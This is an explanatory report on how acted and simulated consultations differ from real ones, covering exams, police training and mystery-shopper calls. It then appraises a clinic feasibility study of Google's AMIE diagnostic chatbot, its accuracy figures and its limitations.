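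The exam and the real consultations differed in more than the acting. The real ones came from a 2003 project on patients with limited English and covered different problems from the exam cases. The 27-second figure comes from other recordings. The size of the gaps is therefore uncertain, but the short scripted opening and the requests that follow it are clearly products of the exam.

### Who leads the conversation

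GP candidates talked more than the actors, but with less experienced candidates the actor may take charge. *The simulation game* (de la Croix and Skelton, 2013) analysed 100 assessed conversations between third-year medical students and standardised patients. The actors asked more direct questions than the students and were more likely to introduce topics. They often declined to follow when a student changed the subject. The actors also closed the consultation, while students asked permission to start wrapping up.

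The actor's greater control over the conversation reverses the usual pattern in medicine, where the professional has more. The most likely explanation is that the actor knows the case and the exercise better than the student does. The study included only role-plays, so its contrast with real consultations depends on other research. It also cannot separate the effect of acting from that of inexperience, since a third-year student might lose control of a conversation with a real patient too.

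De la Croix and Skelton argue that a role-play only has to be realistic enough for its educational purpose. This is a good argument when students are practising, but it is less convincing for an exam that decides who may work as a doctor. Atkins and colleagues worry that such exams partly reward the ability to perform professional communication credibly.

Police training has the same problem. *The (in)authenticity of simulated talk* (Stokoe, 2013) compared the openings of real police interviews with those of training interviews in which someone played the suspect, using the police's own recordings of both. Officers did broadly the same things in both, such as identifying everyone present, but in training they did them more elaborately, and some actions occurred only in training. In one example Atkins describes, officers in training said "my name is" and asked whether they could use the suspect's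 first name, a rapport-building step from the training materials, while officers in real interviews introduced themselves more briefly. Atkins found the same contrast between "my name is doctor" in the exam and "I'm doctor" in practice.

An officer could therefore earn marks for rapport-building that would rarely occur at work. Stokoe's comparison covers only the openings, where the law requires officers to say certain things, so it may not apply to the questioning that follows. If the officers in training were less experienced, that could also explain some of the elaboration.

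### Callers with nothing at stake

In an exam, both people know the consultation is acted, so it is hard to tell whose behaviour has changed. Mystery shopping removes this difficulty because the employee treats the call as genuine. *Can humans simulate talking like other humans?* (Stokoe, Sikveland and colleagues, 2020) compared mystery shoppers' calls to veterinary practices in the UK and Ireland with calls from real pet owners.

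| | Pet owners | Mystery shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 63 | 48 |
| Average length | 1 min 50 s | 1 min 18 s |
| Standard deviation of length | 75 s | 38 s |
| Gave the pet's name unprompted | 27% | 0% |

Most owners called to make an appointment. The shoppers almost always asked what something cost or how it worked, although nobody had scripted this, and they turned down offers of an appointment. Owners spoke of "my dog" or "my lab Brownie", while shoppers were more likely to say "a kitten". When a receptionist asked what the dog weighed, one shopper said "I've no idea". Shoppers stumbled over 15 of 19 questions about breed or weight. The two owners asked such a question answered fluently, but two are too few for a comparison.

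The owners also did things in their calls that no shopper attempted. One woman cancelled her pet's appointment because an insect had bitten her while she was walking the dog and she needed a doctor. Another was too upset to finish her sentence about having her rabbit put to sleep. Stokoe and colleagues attribute the differences to what each caller had at stake, since the owners were looking after an animal and the shoppers were assessing a service.

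Some of the gap comes from the task, because a shopper without a dog cannot book surgery for one, and a person asking for a price has less to say than one describing an illness. Even so, the shoppers' calls varied only half as much in length as the owners'. Studies have repeatedly found that people simulated by language models vary too little, and these calls suggest that the same may be true of people simulated by other people. Stokoe and colleagues conclude that developers of conversational agents face an even harder task than the shoppers did.

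### What a scripted case leaves out

A better actor would not remove every difference, because the script leaves out much of ordinary practice. An exam case states its problem in the opening lines, but a real patient's stated complaint may not be the reason for the visit. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston clinic where patients chatted with an AI system before an urgent appointment. Two of the 114 patients who started had to leave the study because the concerns they wanted to discuss differed from the complaints on record and involved topics the study excluded, pregnancy for one and mental health for the other.

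Atkins and colleagues say that many exams also leave out patients who have several illnesses at once, speak limited English or communicate in an unfamiliar style. The Boston study does not fill this gap, because it admitted only patients with a single main complaint whose records listed English as their primary language.

Physical examination is awkward to script. Clinical tests often leave out invasive examinations, and candidates may not know whether to actually carry out the others. When a candidate starts to examine the patient, the examiner may interrupt or hand over a card with the findings. Atkins and colleagues found that even highly successful candidates hesitated at this point.

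The exam room usually has no computer, and the candidate and the actor have no history together, whereas a doctor who has known a patient for years can leave a great deal unsaid. Real consultations also have interruptions. Atkins and colleagues argue that people talk more when these features of real practice are missing, which may be another reason why exam candidates talk so much.

The GP exam's ten-minute limit reproduces some of the time pressure of a clinic, but in a clinic the pressure also comes from the rest of the day's work. Some of the Boston doctors complained that the AI system's notes arrived outside the time they set aside for preparation, so they had to review the same patient more than once.

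In real practice, cost matters to clients who have to pay. One pet owner phoned to ask the price of the next day's appointment so they could bring the right amount of cash. In an exam, a candidate can recommend an expensive test that nobody has to pay for.

Acted consultations also have no follow-up, because the patient does not exist after the exam. Pilnick, Trusson and colleagues (2018) note in their review of communication training, *Using conversation analysis to inform role play and simulated interaction*, that researchers cannot measure patients' outcomes when actors play the patients. In Boston, by contrast, researchers could check the records eight weeks later. They could also see that one patient had missed the appointment because the symptoms had cleared up.

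### Evidence that practice with actors carries over

Training with actors can still be useful despite these differences. Pilnick and colleagues describe a study that assessed health professionals' communication with both actors (standardised patients) and real patients as part of a training programme. Skills improved in all but one of the training groups, and the skills people used with actors did not differ significantly from those they used with real patients. This suggests that the training carried over, although a small study could miss a real difference.

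In another study they review, medical students said that actors gave more detailed feedback than real patients did. The students also said they prepared less for actors, and that real patients offered information without constant prompting, which fits the recordings from the GP exam.

Pilnick and colleagues propose training actors with recordings of real consultations. An actor who had studied how patients open a consultation could give a 27-second answer instead of an 11-second one. Developers could use the same recordings to improve simulated patients. But a longer opening would make the case harder to standardise, because the candidate's nods and interruptions would affect what the patient said next.

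Making acted consultations realistic can also distress the actors. One project employed actors with intellectual disabilities to play patients with similar disabilities, and the researchers warned that the work could cause the actors stress or anxiety. A patient simulated by a language model would avoid that risk, but its developers would still need recordings of people with such disabilities to check whether it sounded realistic.

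### AMIE with actors

The system in the Boston clinic was Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), which interviews patients by text chat. During the chat, it keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and uses these to choose its next question. It then summarises the information it has gathered and invites corrections before suggesting any diagnosis. The developers adapted it for the clinic using feedback from clinical experts and practice conversations with simulated patients.

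AMIE had already done well in a series of exams with trained actors as patients. It matched or beat primary care doctors at diagnosis in first consultations and at managing illness over several visits, and it also did well in consultations that involved material other than text. In a further study, AMIE took the patient's history and passed its conclusions to a supervising doctor without giving the patient any advice. Its histories, diagnoses and plans were more useful to the supervisor than those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors.

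These exams gave AMIE an advantage because the doctors had to type too, which Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge is not how doctors normally work. The actors' training may not have suited the task either, because people treat chatbots differently from doctors. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* describes users who typed single words without an introduction or changed the subject without explanation. Such behaviour would irritate a doctor but can work well with a chatbot. An actor who has learned to answer a doctor's questions may not think to behave this way.

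### AMIE in a clinic

The clinic study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment while a doctor watched by video call. AMIE ended each chat by suggesting possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with their own doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. One hundred patients completed the chat, and the analysis covers the 98 who attended their appointment. Three doctors later read each patient's records, including test results and specialists' notes, and agreed on the most reasonable diagnosis.

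| Place of the final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| In the first three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| In the first seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

A diagnosis counts as correct in these figures if it was very close to the final one. With 98 patients, the margin of error is about ten percentage points for the first figure and six for the last.

The final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE. The three doctors who read the records did not see AMIE's output, but many of the doctors who had treated the patients did. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it depended largely on what a clinician had concluded, possibly after reading AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test. This could be because the list influenced the clinicians, or because minor illnesses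 that need no test are easier to diagnose. Accuracy was still high for the patients with a confirming test, so any such influence cannot explain most of the result.

A panel of doctors also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, mostly doctors but also some nurse practitioners. Three panel members rated each case. The panel found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the medical record and could examine the patient. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) also mentions the clinicians' experience of working in that clinic.

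The change from the acted exams, where AMIE often came out ahead, does not show that real patients were harder for AMIE than actors, because the doctors' working conditions changed too. They could speak with patients, examine them, look things up and use AMIE's notes. In 57% of the cases where a clinician had read the notes and returned a survey, the clinician thought the chat had changed, or probably changed, what they did in the appointment. This may explain some of the similarity between the two sets of plans.

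The researchers tried to hide the source of each plan by cutting the lists of diagnoses to equal length and having a language model put the plans into a common format. This only partly worked. The panel guessed the source in 84% of cases and was right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of its guesses were correct. A preference among the panel's doctors for plans they thought came from colleagues could have affected the comparison.

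### What the clinic revealed

Several problems had little to do with diagnosis. Older patients often needed more time because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. Many patients needed help with logins, microphones and screen sharing before they could start, and about 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of problems with their devices. Some of these technical problems came from the video supervision, which an ordinary service might not need. But the study required a laptop or desktop computer, so it had already excluded people who had only a phone.

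Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 appointments, and in 16 of those they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's notes. One reason was that staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. Clinicians found the notes helpful in 75% of the other 44 cases, and those interviewed compared them to the work of a third-year medical student. An acted exam could not have predicted how often clinicians would read the notes, because its notes don't go to a busy clinician.

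The panel rated AMIE's conversations with real patients even more highly than reviewers had rated an older version's conversations with actors. Brodeur and colleagues take this as a sign that results with standardised patients translate to practice. That seems fair for experts' ratings, although the newer model probably helped raise them.

Patients gave AMIE mostly favourable ratings, but lower ones than the panel did on all four qualities that both groups rated, including empathy and how well AMIE understood their concerns. They also tended to give lower ratings than the actors in the earlier studies. The gap was clearest on trust, with fewer than half of the patients feeling that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. One likely reason is that an actor's medical history is invented, so the actor has nothing to lose if it leaks.

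However, patients' general attitudes to AI improved after the chat and were still more positive after the appointment. This may not have been due to AMIE alone, because before patients filled in the survey, the supervising doctor had talked to them, dealt with any concerns and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made.

### Selection, supervision and the missing control group

The 100 completed chats amount to about 7% of the clinic's 1,452 urgent appointments during the study. More than half of the appointments were for people over 60, but only 39% of the participants said they were 50 or older. The people who agreed to take part were probably also more comfortable with chatbots than those who did not.

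Clinic staff had already redirected anyone who needed emergency care, and nobody in the study was sent to an emergency department. The study therefore cannot show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency in practice, when a mistake like those in the Oxford trial would be most dangerous.

The supervising doctors could stop a chat if they saw a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked them to, but they never did. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The supervisors did step in with remarks to three patients. They checked one patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, explained to another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE when it told the third that a past operation was still to come. None of these cases met the criteria for a stop, but a patient using AMIE alone would not have had this help.

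Patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this made them less likely to challenge AMIE with claims they had found on the internet. Such challenges can lead a model to give less safe answers, and unsupervised patients might make them more often.

The study had no control group of patients who went straight to their appointment, and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam say it therefore cannot measure how much AMIE improves on the clinic's usual procedure. A clinician who calls the notes helpful may still spend more time reading them than they save. Many of the researchers work for Google, which has an interest in the result, so an independent trial with a control group would be particularly valuable.

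The underlying model also changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations, because replies had become too slow. The results average over both models, which are now old. A hospital considering a newer version could turn the 98 cases into scripts and run them with actors and simulated patients, if the clinic could share the cases safely. Each case has a final diagnosis, so researchers could check whether the new version failed on the same patients as the old one did in the clinic.

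### Other systems used with real patients

Brodeur and colleagues also review other medical AI systems that have dealt with real patients. The safety findings for these systems agree with the Boston result, but most of the systems were closely supervised or did less risky tasks.

- A doctor has to rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot run by the company Alan Health, within 15 minutes. An evaluation found it feasible and generally safe, and doctors strongly approved of its conversations.
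- Staff monitor every reply from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact the patient if one is inappropriate.
- Hippocratic AI's agents handle only low-risk tasks that do not involve diagnosis, and can hand patients over to a nurse.
- In a trial of a language model that took patients' histories before they saw a specialist, the consultations became more efficient and patients felt that their care was better coordinated.

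The last of these provides the best support for AMIE's use in the clinic, because the task is similar and the study measured efficiency, which the Boston study did not. Zeltzer and colleagues evaluated an intake system for online urgent care and found that its diagnoses and plans could be useful. But they studied past cases, and their system combined older kinds of machine learning with fixed rules, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

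Babylon Health's symptom checker, which predates today's language models, operated without supervision. Evaluations found that its accuracy varied, particularly in specialist care, and critics feared that it would misdiagnose people. A low rate of intervention in a supervised study is not evidence that a system would be equally safe without supervision.
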